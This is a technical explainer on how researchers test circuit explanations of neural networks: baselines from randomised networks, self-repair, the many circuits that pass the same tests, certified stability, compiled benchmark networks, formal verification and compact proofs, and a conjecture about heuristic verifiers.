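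How a researcher draws the random circuits can also affect the result. *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared* (2026) found that the overlap between circuits for matched tasks was close to what random selection produces when higher-scoring components are more likely to be selected. Uniform random selection would have been the wrong comparison because it does not account for some components ranking highly on almost any task.

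*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) recommends randomising the network instead of the circuit. Its title refers to a 2009 study that scanned a dead salmon's brain while showing it photographs of people. A standard analysis found brain regions that seemed to respond to the emotions in the photographs. The equivalent test in interpretability applies the whole method to B copies of the network with random weights. If c of these copies score at least as well as the trained network, the p-value is (1 + c)/(B + 1), so 20 copies are enough to get below 0.05 if none of them scores that well.

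The paper demonstrates the test on probes, simple classifiers that predict a property of the input from a network's activations. Probes that predicted whether a film review was positive did better than guessing at every layer of the language model BERT, but they were not significantly better at any layer than probes on 100 randomised copies of the model. Guessing was too weak a baseline because much of the information is already in the input words and survives random layers. The same could happen with a circuit whose task mostly requires copying its input.

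### Allowing for the search

Rerunning the whole method on every random copy also corrects for selection, since each search has the same opportunity to find a high score by chance. *Readable, Faithful, Used* compares 1,089 locations in a model. If none of them mattered and each had a 5% chance of passing a test, about 54 would pass. The study therefore shuffles the labels of its data many times, records the best score among all locations each time, and compares these scores with the best score under the original labels. It also chooses locations using three prompt templates and scores them on a fourth.

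Li and colleagues applied the same idea to their search for heads that respond to the numbers of Bs and Cs in a sequence. They randomly swapped the labels "many Bs" and "few Bs" within pairs of prompts and repeated the entire search, including the shortlisting of heads. None of 99 repetitions matched the result with the true labels, which gives p = 0.01, the smallest value that 99 repetitions allow. They could do this for only one of their four letter orders. In the other three, the order and the counts determine the whole sequence, so all the prompt pairs are identical and effectively provide only one observation.

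These corrections do not help if the wrong circuit gets the higher score. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (2026) compares circuits of equal size found by the same search method, and checks whether the more faithful one also behaves better on held-out data. In one group of circuits found by EAP-IG, the worse circuit had the higher faithfulness score in 24.4% of comparisons with resample ablation and 46.2% with mean ablation. A larger sample would make the score more precise, but not a better guide to which circuit to choose.

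## Several circuits that pass the same tests, and networks whose circuit is known

More than one circuit can pass every test described so far. Wang and colleagues give the example of a model with two identical circuits, each of which is faithful by itself. A good score therefore supports the claim that a circuit can produce the behaviour, but not the claim that the model produces it only in this way. A single rival circuit refutes the second claim, and checking one rival on a list of inputs is quick. Ruling out every rival is much harder, because there are exponentially many candidates.

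### Components that make up for a loss

When a researcher ablates a component, later components often change in ways that partly restore the output. This is called self-repair. A head's direct effect is the amount its own output adds to the right answer's logit. In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, Rushing and Nanda (2024) measure self-repair by comparing the direct effect with how much that logit falls when they ablate the head and let everything after it respond. If the direct effect is 0.5 and the logit falls by only 0.2, self-repair has made up 0.3.

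In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) ablated the layers of a 7-billion-parameter model one at a time on 1,209 prompts about facts. When they ablated a middle layer, later layers restored about 70% of the lost logit. The model had been trained without dropout, a technique that switches off random parts of a network during training, so dropout cannot be the only cause of self-repair. Wang and colleagues had suspected that it produced the backup heads.

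One cause is that, before the final matrix, a transformer divides the residual stream by a number proportional to its length. Ablating a head usually shortens the stream, so the model divides by a smaller number and every remaining contribution grows. Suppose the right answer's logit is 15, of which the head supplies 0.5, and the rest grows by 2%. The new logit is 14.5 × 1.02 = 14.79, so it falls by 0.21 instead of 0.5. Rushing and Nanda roughly estimate that this rescaling offsets 30% of a head's direct effect on average.

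Another cause of self-repair is reduced suppression, because the Negative Name Movers have less to suppress once a researcher ablates the Name Movers. *Copy Suppression* (2023) attributes 39% of the self-repair in the IOI circuit to two Negative Name Movers. In GPT-2 XL, *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) found 0.97 logits of repair after ablating ten heads, of which 0.51 came from heads and MLP layers outside the copy-suppressing group.

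The word "backup" suggests a component that switches on in an emergency. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that most compensating components do the same thing all the time. They varied the strength λ of an upstream signal, with λ = 1 for the intact model, 0 for no signal and −1 for the opposite signal, and described a later component's contribution as

own + γλ.

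Of 81 later components in four language models, 68 had a slope γ that was clearly not zero, and lines fitted at three strengths predicted the results at intermediate strengths fairly well. Seven of the ten IOI heads that the intervention could reach also followed such a line, all with a negative slope. A component with own = 0.5 and γ = −0.5 looks dormant because it contributes nothing in the intact model, but it contributes 0.5 when the signal is gone, without any change in how it responds to the signal.

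Whatever its cause, self-repair makes tests that ablate one component at a time misleading. In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, removing the three Name Movers lowered GPT-2 small's logit difference from 2.57 by only 0.28. Removing them together with the eight Backup Name Movers did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of the individual effects. Tests of single heads therefore understate the importance of the Name Movers and can miss the backups altogether. The paper proves that a perfectly dormant backup and an irrelevant component can have identical activations, gradients and ablation effects in the intact model.

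Its remedy is to measure each head's effect in the intact model and again after removing a chosen group of heads, then look for effects that grow. For the 141 heads other than the Name Movers, this takes 284 evaluations. A randomly chosen backup head then ranks above a randomly chosen non-backup head 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best score that uses only the intact model. The researcher still has to know which group to remove.

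Redundancy can also hide a component when nothing compensates for it. *Vision-Default, Prior-Override* (2026) studies models shown an image that conflicts with what they have learned about the world. In Qwen-VL 7B, ablating 21 heads together changed some of the answers, and in 85.5% of those cases ablating any one of the heads alone left the answer unchanged. In PaliGemma 3B the share was 35.3%. Ablating single heads did shift the logits, so a test that records only the final answer would miss contributions that a continuous score detects.

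Rushing and Nanda think self-repair is less of a problem for circuits than for exact measurements. Self-repair is usually incomplete, and a few components matter far more than the rest, so an important head tends to stand out even if its measured effect is too small. Borderline components are more likely to be missed, and on some prompts the repair is complete or even exceeds the loss.

### Counting every explanation of a small network

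Nobody can list all the circuits in a language model that pass a given test. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) therefore trained networks small enough for a computer to test every possible circuit. One network had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed the XOR of two inputs. The team ran each of its subgraphs on its own, which is equivalent to zero-ablating the rest of the network, and found 85 that gave the correct output on all the test data.

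They then tried to label the neurons of each circuit with logic gates such as AND and OR. A labelling counted as valid if every neuron's activations fitted its gate, given the labels of the neurons that feed into it. The 85 circuits had an average of 535.8 valid labellings each, or about 45,500 in total.

A small example shows how one neuron can have two labels. Let a and b be 0 or 1, and let a network compute

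- p = a + b
- q = max(0, a + b − 1)
- r = max(0, 1 − a − b)
- output = (1 + p − 3q − r)/2

The output is the XOR of a and b. Neuron q is 1 only if both inputs are 1, and r is 1 only if both are 0, so q and r are enough to determine the output. Two labels fit the activations of neuron p, which takes the values 0, 1 and 2. It computes OR if we count 1 and 2 as "true", and AND if we count only 2 as "true".

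Interventions can rule out such labels. If p stands for OR, its values 1 and 2 mean the same thing, so replacing one with the other should not change the output. But replacing 1 with 2 raises the output from 1 to 1.5. The AND label fails in the same way, because replacing 1 with 0 lowers the output to 0.5.

But more than one explanation can pass the same intervention tests. Méloux and colleagues also took two algorithms for XOR and searched the trained network for neurons that could hold their intermediate values. They accepted a match only if interchange interventions always gave the result the algorithm predicted. They found 159 matches, including some for each algorithm.

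The numbers grow quickly with network size. When the team widened both hidden layers from two neurons to five, the median number of labelled circuits rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of perfect matches with an algorithm rose from 8 to 3,700. No network had exactly one labelled circuit, and fewer than 2% had exactly one perfect match. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the numbers, at least up to four gates.

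The team could not enumerate the circuits of a larger network that tells handwritten zeros from ones, so they enumerated those in its last few layers, which have three neurons each, and found 3,209 valid circuits. If the earlier layers contain a valid circuit, each of the 3,209 can complete it, so the whole network has at least 3,209 valid circuits.

These counts somewhat overstate the disagreement. A circuit only had to give the right answers, so a perfect circuit with a useless neuron attached was counted as a second one. Requiring circuits to be minimal would remove many of these duplicates, but Méloux and colleagues report that choosing the simplest or sparsest explanation still left more than one.

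### Seventy-five circuits for one copying task

Repeated searches in language models also find circuits that differ in structure but do the same job, such as the copying circuits in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, mentioned earlier. Each prompt in that paper consisted of five random words, a target word, ten more random words and then the first five again, and the model had to continue with the target. The words came from one of four frequency bands, from rare to common, or from a mixture of all four. Three searches for each combination of five models and five kinds of input produced 75 circuits.

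In Pythia-1.4B, two circuits for the same band shared on average 38.5% of their combined edges, and two circuits for different bands shared 36.6%. Most of the variation therefore appears even when the kind of input stays the same. It makes little difference to performance, since in all five models circuits were on average about as accurate on data from another search of the same band as on data from their own search.

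To test whether the differences between bands matter, the team started with the edges that occur for all five kinds of input and added those that occur for only one band. In Pythia-1.4B, this raised accuracy on that band by 76 percentage points and on the other inputs by 73. If the added edges computed something only for rare words, they should have helped much less with common ones. The similar gains fit the earlier finding that the edges shared by most kinds of input are enough for almost full performance in the four larger models. The team also swapped activations between prompts from different bands, and in these four models the output followed the swapped-in activation at least 94% of the time.

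The circuits are not fully interchangeable. In Pythia-1.4B, circuits for rarer words scored 92.1% on common words, but circuits for common words scored only 71.7% on rarer ones. The team attributes this to size, since the circuits for rarer words are larger and contain many of the other circuits' edges. The smaller circuits are still a worse description of how the model handles rare words.

Source-level evaluation, a lenient way of running a circuit, can hide such differences. In edge-level evaluation, only the circuit's own edges carry activations from the real prompt. In source-level evaluation, a component with at least one edge in the circuit keeps all its outgoing edges. If a head sends its output to 100 later components and the circuit includes one of those connections, source-level evaluation also restores the other 99.

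Pythia-1.4B gave the right answer about 12% of the time with only the edges common to all five kinds of input, and about 97% of the time when the source components of those edges kept all their edges. This difference of 85 percentage points was the largest. The smallest was 22 points, in Pythia-70M. The common edges are a deliberately incomplete circuit, so scores for a complete circuit may be inflated much less. Miller and colleagues' tests of the IOI circuit showed that edge-level scores are not always lower.

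### Could the tests have found a real difference?

The finding that the copying circuits work alike would mean little if the tests always gave that result. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* therefore constructs a case where two mechanisms differ, using ten small transformers trained on prompts that start with one of two cue tokens. After one cue, the model has to find an earlier occurrence of the last token and copy what followed it. After the other, it has to ignore the rest of the prompt and answer from a memorised table.

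Seven of the ten models learned both rules. In six of them, ablating the attention heads after the first layer damaged copying but not the memorised answers, and ablating the MLP blocks in the same layers did the reverse. This established, before any search for circuits, that the two rules used different components. The team then applied the same methods as before to these six models:

| | Same rule | Different rules |
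|---|---|---|
| Shared edges, as a share of combined edges | 79% | 21% |
| Accuracy on the other search's or rule's data | Practically unchanged | 58% |

Adding the edges specific to one rule did not help with the other, whereas edges specific to one frequency band had helped with all the bands. The tests can therefore detect separate mechanisms, at least in small models trained to have them. Mechanisms in pretrained models may overlap much more, and the control does not show whether the tests would separate those.

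Differences in structure can also accompany differences in behaviour. Sun (2025), in *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization*, ranked the edges of Gemma-2-2B by their importance for adding numbers of various lengths. The rankings formed separate groups depending on whether the first or second number was longer. The model's accuracy also differed between the two orders, in some cases by more than 20 percentage points. This makes different mechanisms more plausible than in the copying task, but comparing rankings cannot confirm them. A more direct test would be to run the circuit for one order on sums in the other order.

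### A certificate of stability

If a search can return many different circuits, a researcher may want to know which parts depend on the particular prompts. Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Circuits*, describe a procedure that works with any search method:

1. Make a smaller dataset by deleting each example with probability p.
2. Run the search on what is left.
3. Repeat this many times (the team used 1,000 runs) and count how often each component is in the circuit.
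4. Include a component if its share of the votes is reliably above a threshold τ, such as 0.9. Exclude it if the share of votes against it is reliably above τ. Otherwise abstain, which also leaves it out of the final circuit.

The procedure then guarantees that the decisions would survive any r changes to the dataset, where a change adds, removes or replaces one example, and

r = log(1.5 − τ) / log p, rounded down.

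To derive the formula, suppose someone replaces r examples. With probability pʳ, step 1 deletes all of them, and the search gets the same data it would have had without the replacement. The replacement can therefore change a component's probability of being selected by at most 1 − pʳ. A component that started above τ stays above one half if τ − (1 − pʳ) ≥ ½, or pʳ ≥ 1.5 − τ. Solving for r gives the formula. For τ = 0.9 and p = 0.95, the largest whole number r can be is 9.

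The argument shows only that the majority vote would stay the same. A component's share could still fall below τ on the changed dataset, and a new run of the procedure would then abstain on that component.

On the IOI task, the certified circuit in GPT-2 small had 12.9% of the model's edges, compared with 30% for the circuit found by the ordinary search method, and both circuits got every test prompt right. The guarantee covered nine changes to a set of 100 prompts. For image models, it covered only one change to a dataset of 50 pictures. Deleting each prompt with probability 0.99 raised the guarantee to 50 or more changes on the greater-than task. This leaves an average of one prompt out of 100, so the resulting circuit consists of the edges that a search tends to find with hardly any data.

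The extra computing time is modest because a program can save the calculations for each example and reuse them. For an image model, 1,000 runs took 2.4 seconds, compared with 1.0 second for a single run.

The certificate shows that the result is stable, but a stable result can still be wrong. A search that ignored the data and always returned the same ten edges would get a unanimous vote, and no number of changes to the data could alter its answer. More realistically, if every prompt in the dataset shares some irrelevant feature, a component that responds to this feature may win nearly every vote. The guarantee also covers only which components the procedure selects, so a researcher still has to test separately how faithfully the resulting circuit follows the model, as Anani and colleagues did.

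### Networks built around a known circuit

The most direct way to find out whether a test can recognise the right circuit is to apply it to a network whose circuit is known. Tracr, a compiler that DeepMind released in 2023, produces such networks by translating a short program, for example one that counts how often a letter has occurred, into the weights of a transformer. Researchers therefore know which variable each component computes, where the network stores it and which later components read it. They can also make wrong circuits, by removing a needed edge or adding a useless one, and count how many a test accepts.

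The results on compiled networks are encouraging. Both compiled circuits that Shi and colleagues examined passed their three strictest tests, and the automated searches that Miller and colleagues tried produced no errors when judged by the matching kind of ablation. But the work by Miller and colleagues also showed that a researcher who knows the whole program must still choose an ablation before they can say which circuit is right.

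Compiled networks also have an unusually simple structure. Tracr normally gives every variable its own directions in the residual stream, and most of the weights are zero. Trained networks often store several features in overlapping directions, and they contain the backups and suppressing components described above. A test that rejects the correct circuit of a compiled network is clearly faulty, but a test that accepts it has only handled an easy case and may still fail on GPT-2.

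InterpBench (Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues, 2024) is a collection of transformers that fall between compiled and ordinary networks. Their weights are learned by gradient descent, but the training also controls where the computation happens. The designers choose an algorithm and assign each of its variables to a component. During training, they swap the activations of these components between inputs and penalise the network unless its output changes as the algorithm's would. They also penalise it if swapping the activation of a component with no assigned variable changes the output. The trained weights look more like an ordinary network's than compiled weights do, but the network implements the intended circuit only to the extent that training succeeded.

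The intended circuit should do well under interchange interventions and resample ablation, because the network was trained for this. The second penalty also discourages backup components outside the circuit. A checker that works on InterpBench has therefore not been tested against the self-repair that causes much trouble in ordinary models.

MIB, the benchmark of Mueller and colleagues, includes one InterpBench model, where it can compare a method's ranking of edges directly with the known circuit. Its other models, from GPT-2 small to Llama 3.1, are ordinary language models whose circuits are not known. On these, MIB can only measure faithfulness, so a high score shows that a method finds faithful circuits but not that they are the right ones.

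A method's rank on such a benchmark may not carry over to other tasks. According to *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, a version of the gradient method EAP-IG has the best average performance on MIB. But on the paper's own copying task, EAP-IG's circuits in the four larger Pythia models recovered 2% to 15% of the model's accuracy, while circuits of the same size from ACDC, a slower search method, recovered 79% to 99%.

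### Does it matter if there are several?

Méloux and colleagues describe two responses to their counts. One is that the criteria are too weak, because a mechanistic explanation should state how the network really works, yet thousands of incompatible explanations meet the criteria. A stricter criterion could require an explanation to account for every component and give a causal reason why the ones it leaves out do not matter. Self-repair makes this hard to satisfy, because a component can be irrelevant in the intact model but essential after an ablation.

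On the pragmatic view, an explanation only has to be useful for prediction and control, and several can be useful at once. Méloux and colleagues compare this with classical mechanics, where the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations describe the world in different terms but predict the same motions. They also doubt that a unique explanation is always attainable.

Stating the claim precisely resolves much of the dispute. If two circuits with mostly different edges reproduce the model's answers on the same prompts equally well, it is true that each reproduces them but false that either is "the circuit for copying". *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* recommends against treating a single discovered circuit as the mechanism, and suggests running the search at least three times and keeping the edges found in most runs.

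The choice between faithful circuits can matter for controlling a model. If a network contains two identical circuits and a researcher knows about only one, they will expect ablating it to stop the behaviour, but the other circuit will keep producing it. If two explanations imply the same result for every intervention that anyone could carry out, no experiment can decide between them, and a researcher who wants only to predict and control the model has no reason to prefer either.

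## Mathematical proof as a way of checking a circuit

The tests described so far run the model on only some inputs. A proof can cover inputs that nobody has run, because it is derived from the weights. No fast method can do this for every network unless P = NP, but a proof may be feasible if the network is small, the claim covers a limited set of inputs, or someone already understands how the network works.

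### Bounding the difference over a region

A neural network verifier is a program that takes a network, a region of inputs and a condition on the output, and tries to prove that every input in the region meets the condition. Suppose a model computes max(0, x) + 0.1 · max(0, x − 1), the circuit keeps only the first term, and x can be anything from 0 to 2. Because both receive the same x, the first term cancels when their outputs are subtracted, and the gap never exceeds 0.1. A verifier that used only the two output ranges, 0 to 2.1 for the model and 0 to 2 for the circuit, would have to allow for a gap of 2.1, in case the model outputs 2.1 while the circuit outputs 0.

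Hadad and colleagues join the model and a copy of the circuit into one network with a shared input. In the copy, fixed values replace everything outside the circuit. The joined network outputs both sets of logits, and the researchers use an existing verifier, α,β-CROWN, to try to prove that the two sets stay within a tolerance of each other.

Verifiers of this kind first enclose each neuron's output between straight lines. In the example, max(0, x − 1) lies between 0 and x/2 for every x from 0 to 2, which is enough to prove that the gap is at most 0.1. If the lines are too loose, the verifier splits the problem into two cases, one with a neuron on and one with it off, and bounds each separately. Every split can double the number of cases, so the running time can grow exponentially with the number of neurons.

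The team's smallest fully connected network reads handwritten digits from MNIST. Its three layers have 13, 11 and 10 neurons, or 34 in total (the paper gives 31). The team took 100 batches, each with three images of the same digit. The region for a batch contains every image that differs from one of the three by at most 0.01 in each pixel. A circuit passes if its logit for the correct digit stays within 2 of the model's for every image in the region when everything outside the circuit is set to zero (zero ablation).

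A greedy search removed neurons one by one as long as the circuit kept passing. One version tested each candidate only on the three images, while the other used the verifier to certify the whole region at every step. The team did the same for three other networks, using whole filters (pattern detectors that an image network applies at every position) as components.

| Task | Hold over the region: tested / certified | Search time in seconds: tested / certified | Average size: tested / certified |
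|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST digits | 19.2% / 100% | 0.3 / 612 | 12.6 / 15.8 of 34 neurons |
| CIFAR-10 (photographs of objects) | 46.5% / 100% | 0.2 / 2,971 | 16.5 / 19.2 of 72 filters |
| Traffic signs | 27.6% / 100% | 0.1 / 991 | 28.9 / 29.6 of 48 filters |
| Aircraft taxiing | 9.5% / 100% | 0.01 / 180 | 5.8 / 6.8 of 8 filters |

The times are for whole searches. At one query per neuron, an average check on MNIST took about 18 seconds.

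The certified circuits reach 100% by construction, since the search keeps only what the verifier has approved. The low percentages for the tested circuits are more informative, although three images make a weak test. A search that also tested random points from the region would probably do better, but it could still miss the worst points. The two kinds of circuit differ by only a few neurons. On MNIST, an average of 4.1 neurons appeared only in the certified circuit and 0.8 only in the tested one.

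A certificate covers only the claim the researcher wrote down. Here the claim concerns one logit out of ten, so another digit could overtake the correct one in the circuit but not in the model. Hadad and colleagues also tried requiring all ten logits to stay within 4 of the model's. Only 6% of the tested circuits met this condition over the region, and the certified circuits grew to 28.1 of the 34 neurons. When they required only that the circuit keep at least half of the model's lead over the runner-up, 73% of the tested circuits met the condition.

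Larger regions also require larger circuits. When each pixel could change by 0.05 instead of 0.01, none of the tested circuits remained valid, and the certified ones needed an average of 28.8 neurons. The guarantee is then strong, but the circuit is almost the whole network, so it explains little.

### Bounding the effect of replacement values

A similar joint network can check patching robustness, which requires the circuit to tolerate replacement values from every input in a region. On MNIST, 58.0% of the circuits found with zero ablation and 55.7% of those found with mean ablation passed this test. On CIFAR-10, 46.4% and 33.3% passed, respectively. Finding a certified circuit took 12 minutes on MNIST and 90 minutes on CIFAR-10. The certified CIFAR-10 circuits contained an average of 65.6 of the 72 filters.

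The replacement values in this experiment come from slight variations of the same image, so they still carry information about it. If the region shrank to the image itself, even the empty circuit would pass, because every component would have its normal value. The certificate therefore shows that small changes outside the circuit don't matter much, but not what would happen if the values came from an unrelated image, as in ordinary resample ablation.

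The main obstacle is network size. The largest of the four networks, which classifies traffic signs, has about 270,000 weights, compared with 124 million in GPT-2 small. Hadad and colleagues acknowledge that verifiers are still limited for state-of-the-art models. Even for these small networks, they limited case-splitting to 45 seconds per query, and about 1% of the final checks on MNIST and CIFAR-10 ended without an answer.

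Language models raise a further problem because prompts are discrete. A region around the vectors that represent a prompt may contain no other prompt, so a correct certificate for that region could cover only one real input. A useful region would have to be a set of prompts, such as all sentences that fit a template.

### Using an explanation to shorten a proof

A verifier works the same way whether or not anyone understands the network. Gross and colleagues asked whether an explanation of a network could make a proof shorter. Their transformers, which return the largest of four numbers, have one attention head and no MLP blocks. The head attends mostly to the largest number and copies what it attends to. The attention a number receives is multiplied by about 3.4 for each increase of 1 in its value, so on the sequence 12, 10, 11, 5 the head gives about 73% of its attention to 12, 21% to 11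 and 6% to 10.

Each of their theorems gives a lower limit on a model's accuracy over all possible inputs. The proof combines a mathematical argument that a program never overestimates the accuracy, whatever the weights are, with a run of that program on the model's actual weights. The argument is short compared with the run, so they measure the proof's length by the number of operations in the run.

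Accuracy here means agreement with the true maximum, so the theorem does not claim that the explanation is faithful. Proving the theorem still tests the explanation, because the proofs that need less computation rely on it. If the explanation omits something important, a proof based on it will give a weaker guarantee.

The brute-force proof uses no explanation of how the model works. The program runs the model on all 64⁴ inputs and counts the correct answers. This takes about 2⁴⁷ operations and gives the exact accuracy, which averages 99.92% across the 151 models.

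The cubic proof relies on how a single attention head combines information. For a given last number in the sequence and a given wrong answer, each number pushes the model towards or away from that wrong answer by an amount that doesn't depend on the other numbers, apart from small effects of position. The model is right if these pushes add up in favour of the right answer.

If 11 pushes the model harder towards the wrong answer than 10 does, then replacing 10 with 11 in the earlier sequence 12, 10, 11, 5 can only make the output worse. If it doesn't, replacing 11 with 10 can't improve the output. So if the model is right on both 12, 11, 11, 5 and 12, 10, 10, 5, it must be right on the original sequence.

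The program therefore needs to check only sequences with at most three different numbers: the largest, the last and one other. There are at most 64³ = 262,144 such combinations, and the program assumes the least favourable order for each. Because it also reuses intermediate results, it needs only 2²⁵ operations, about four million times fewer than brute force. The guaranteed accuracy drops to 95.3%, partly because the program must count a sequence as wrong whenever one of the simpler sequences checked in its place fails, even if the model gets the original sequence right.

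The sub-cubic proofs need the rest of the explanation to avoid checking every combination of three numbers. The attention a number receives depends on its size and hardly at all on the last number in the sequence, so numbers far below the largest receive little attention. The program can treat these numbers as a group and assume that the sequence contains the most harmful one. It makes a similar assumption about the last number's direct effect on the output, which bypasses the attention head.

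| Proof | Cases the program considers | Operations | Guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brute force | Every sequence | 2⁴⁷ | 99.92% |
| Cubic | Largest, last and one other number | 2²⁵ | 95.3% |
| Sub-cubic | Pairs of numbers | 2²¹ | 70.2% |

The computation saved grows quickly with the length of the sequence. By the paper's formulas, going from four numbers to ten would require about 170 billion times as much computation for brute force, but only about 6 times as much for the cubic proof.

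### Assuming the worst

A proof can't rely on ablation experiments, because the unexplained part of the model might behave differently on untested inputs. Unless the program computes what that part does, it has to assume the values that would lower the model's performance most. Gross and colleagues call this pessimal ablation. For example, removing the effect of position on attention leaves accuracy almost unchanged, but a proof that doesn't calculate this effect has to assume that it always favours the wrong number.

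Separate worst-case assumptions can contradict each other. Suppose the right answer's lead is f + g, where f = 0 and g = 5 if the largest number is even, and f = 5 and g = 0 if it is odd. The lead is always 5, but a program that minimises f and g separately gets 0 + 0 = 0, which would require the largest number to be both even and odd.

The paper's remedy is to move the predictable part of g into f before looking for the minimum. If g also varies a little with a third quantity, the program adds g's average over that quantity to f and uses the worst case only for the remainder. Without this step, the sub-cubic proof's guarantee falls from 70.2% to 34.9%.

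The most serious difficulty arises when many small errors pass through several steps. The model's attention scores come from multiplying several matrices of weights. In the product, the pattern "larger numbers get more attention" is about 620 times as strong as the next strongest pattern, so approximating the product by this pattern alone introduces little error. To avoid the computation needed to multiply the matrices, Gross and colleagues also tried approximating each matrix separately and assuming that the errors combine in the worst way. This gave a limit on the total error that was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, so the proof guaranteed nothing useful.

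Such limits can grow quickly. Suppose a neuron adds up 768 inputs with weights of +0.036 or −0.036, and each input has an error of 0.01 in a random direction. Most of the errors cancel, so the neuron's output typically also has an error of about 0.01. If all the errors pointed in the most harmful direction, the output error would be 0.28, about 28 times as large. After three such layers, the typical error is still about 0.01, but assuming the worst in each layer gives a limit about 21,000 times as large.

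To avoid this, a proof has to either calculate how the errors combine, which makes it longer, or give a reason why they cancel. Gross and colleagues suspect that in many cases there is no short reason that a human could understand. Their experiments used a model with one layer and one head, so the problem is likely to be much worse in a deeper model like GPT-2.

### What a guarantee reveals about an explanation

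A weak guarantee can mean that the model is bad, the explanation is incomplete or the proof is wasteful. The models here are almost always right, so the sub-cubic proof's guarantee of 70.2% reflects the explanation and the proof. Gross and colleagues compared models under proofs that keep only the strongest pattern in the attention scores. Models in which this pattern was more dominant tended to have better guarantees, even when the proofs were the same length, so the guarantee can be used to grade explanations.

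They also counted how many numbers a person would still need to describe a model's behaviour after accepting the structure that the proof assumes. Brute force assumes no structure and leaves 2³⁰ numbers, one for every combination of input and possible answer. Shorter proofs generally leave fewer, with about 2¹⁴ for the cubic proof and about 2¹³ for the sub-cubic proof.

In a 2025 comparison of ways to evaluate explanations, Ayonrinde and Jaburi judged compact proofs promising because the method accounts for many qualities of a good explanation. However, a brute-force proof gives a perfect guarantee without explaining anything, so judging an explanation requires considering the length of the proof as well as the guarantee.

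Another way to handle compounding errors is to estimate the model's accuracy rather than guarantee a minimum. The Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit that funded the work of Gross and colleagues, produced such an estimate for the same kind of model. Its method roughly follows the cubic proof but approximates the errors instead of assuming the worst about them. The estimate is much closer to the true accuracy than the guarantees are, but unlike a guarantee, it could be too high.

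### Must a short certificate exist?

Better techniques might shorten the proofs, but some true claims may have no short proof. Every false global claim has a certificate of polynomial length that a program can check in polynomial time. If every true one did too, the coNP-complete problem of checking global claims would also be in NP, and NP would equal coNP.

Most complexity theorists expect the two classes to differ. If they do, some true claims that a circuit agrees with its model on every input have no short certificate. This is a stronger obstacle than the lack of a fast algorithm, because even someone with unlimited time to search for a proof couldn't find one that others could check quickly.

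Like the other hardness results, this one leaves open whether the networks people train usually have short certificates. There is some reason to hope they do, because a trained network behaves in a way that would be very unlikely if its weights were random, and one might expect such behaviour to have an explanation.

### The no-coincidence conjecture

The mathematician Timothy Gowers has proposed a general principle that outrageous coincidences in mathematics happen for a reason. For example, if 11% of the digits of π were 3s instead of the expected 10%, mathematicians would look for an explanation and expect to find one. The Alignment Research Center's *A computational no-coincidence principle* turns this idea into a precise conjecture, which the Center first formulated in 2023.

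The conjecture concerns reversible logic circuits. These are whole programs built from logic gates, not parts of a neural network, and they never give the same output for two different inputs. Let R be such a circuit with 3n input bits and 3n output bits. Call R zero-avoiding if no input that ends in n zeros produces an output that also ends in n zeros. The conjecture is:

> There is a polynomial-time algorithm V that receives a reversible circuit R and a string of advice π, such that
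>
> - for every zero-avoiding R, some π of length polynomial in the size of R makes V accept;
> - for 99% of random reversible circuits R, no π makes V accept.

The Center suggests building a random circuit from n² layers. Each layer randomly divides the 3n wires into groups of three and applies a randomly chosen reversible gate to each group.

When n = 20, about 1.1 trillion inputs end in 20 zeros. If R scrambles its inputs like a random permutation, each of these has about a one-in-a-million chance of producing an output that also ends in 20 zeros, so about a million should do so. The probability that none does is about e^(−2ⁿ), or 10⁻⁴⁵⁵⁰⁰⁰. There are fewer than 10⁷⁰⁰⁰⁰ ways to build such a random circuit, so chance alone should not produce even one in which no input ending in 20 zeros gives an output ending in 20 zeros.

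The easy examples of zero-avoiding circuits have an obvious structure. For instance, a circuit that flips every bit turns an input ending in zeros into an output ending in ones. The conjecture is that every zero-avoiding circuit has some structure that makes it zero-avoiding, and that a short string is enough to identify this structure.

The Center rejected a simpler version about circuits that output 1 on every input, because V could ignore the advice and run the circuit on a few random inputs. Random inputs are of little use for the chosen property, because in a typical random circuit only one in 2ⁿ of the relevant inputs violates it. For n = 100, a checker would need about 10³⁰ tries to find a violation.

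### Why 99% matters

Deciding whether a circuit is zero-avoiding is coNP-hard. So if V had to reject every circuit that isn't zero-avoiding, whatever the advice, π would be an ordinary certificate and the conjecture would be equivalent to NP = coNP.

To see this, take a logical formula with n variables and build a reversible circuit whose input consists of three blocks x, y and z of n bits each. If x satisfies the formula, the circuit outputs its input unchanged. Otherwise it flips every bit of z. Now consider an input where z is all zeros. The output ends in n zeros if x satisfies the formula and in n ones if it doesn't. The circuit is therefore zero-avoiding exactly when the formula is unsatisfiable. (The Center's footnote has "satisfiable" here, but its own construction gives the opposite.)

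Allowing mistakes on 1% of random circuits makes V's task much easier, because most random objects look random in ways that are simple to check. For example, the share of zeros in a long random string of bits is almost certainly between 49.9% and 50.1%. V could accept every circuit with an unusual mix of gates as possibly zero-avoiding, which would affect very few random circuits. Under the 100% version, V would have to classify each of these unusual circuits correctly. The Center believes that NP and coNP differ, so it expects the 100% version to be false, but it expects the 99% version to be true.

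The wording is slightly ambiguous because a random circuit could itself be zero-avoiding, in which case V should accept it. In the discussion of the post, Jacob Hilton of the Center replied that this makes no difference if only a tiny fraction of random circuits are zero-avoiding, which he considers very likely.

### What a verifier of heuristic arguments would guarantee

The Center describes V as a verifier for heuristic arguments, which give good reasons to believe something without proving it. If V accepts a circuit, this is evidence that the circuit has a structure that could make it zero-avoiding, but the circuit may still not be zero-avoiding.

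One of the Center's examples shows how large the difference can be. Suppose a circuit leaves the first n bits alone and scrambles the other 2n with no visible pattern. Effectively, only 2ⁿ inputs are then relevant instead of 2²ⁿ, and each has a 2⁻ⁿ chance of violating the property. On average one input violates it, and the probability that none does is about 1/e, or 37%. V has to accept the 37% of these circuits that have no violation. If nothing visible distinguishes them from the rest, V will accept the other 63% too, so most of its acceptances in this group would be wrong.

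The 1% limit applies only to random circuits. The conjecture gives no error rate for trained neural networks or for circuits designed to fool V, both of which are far from random. V could therefore accept a well-structured circuit that fails on a single hidden trigger.

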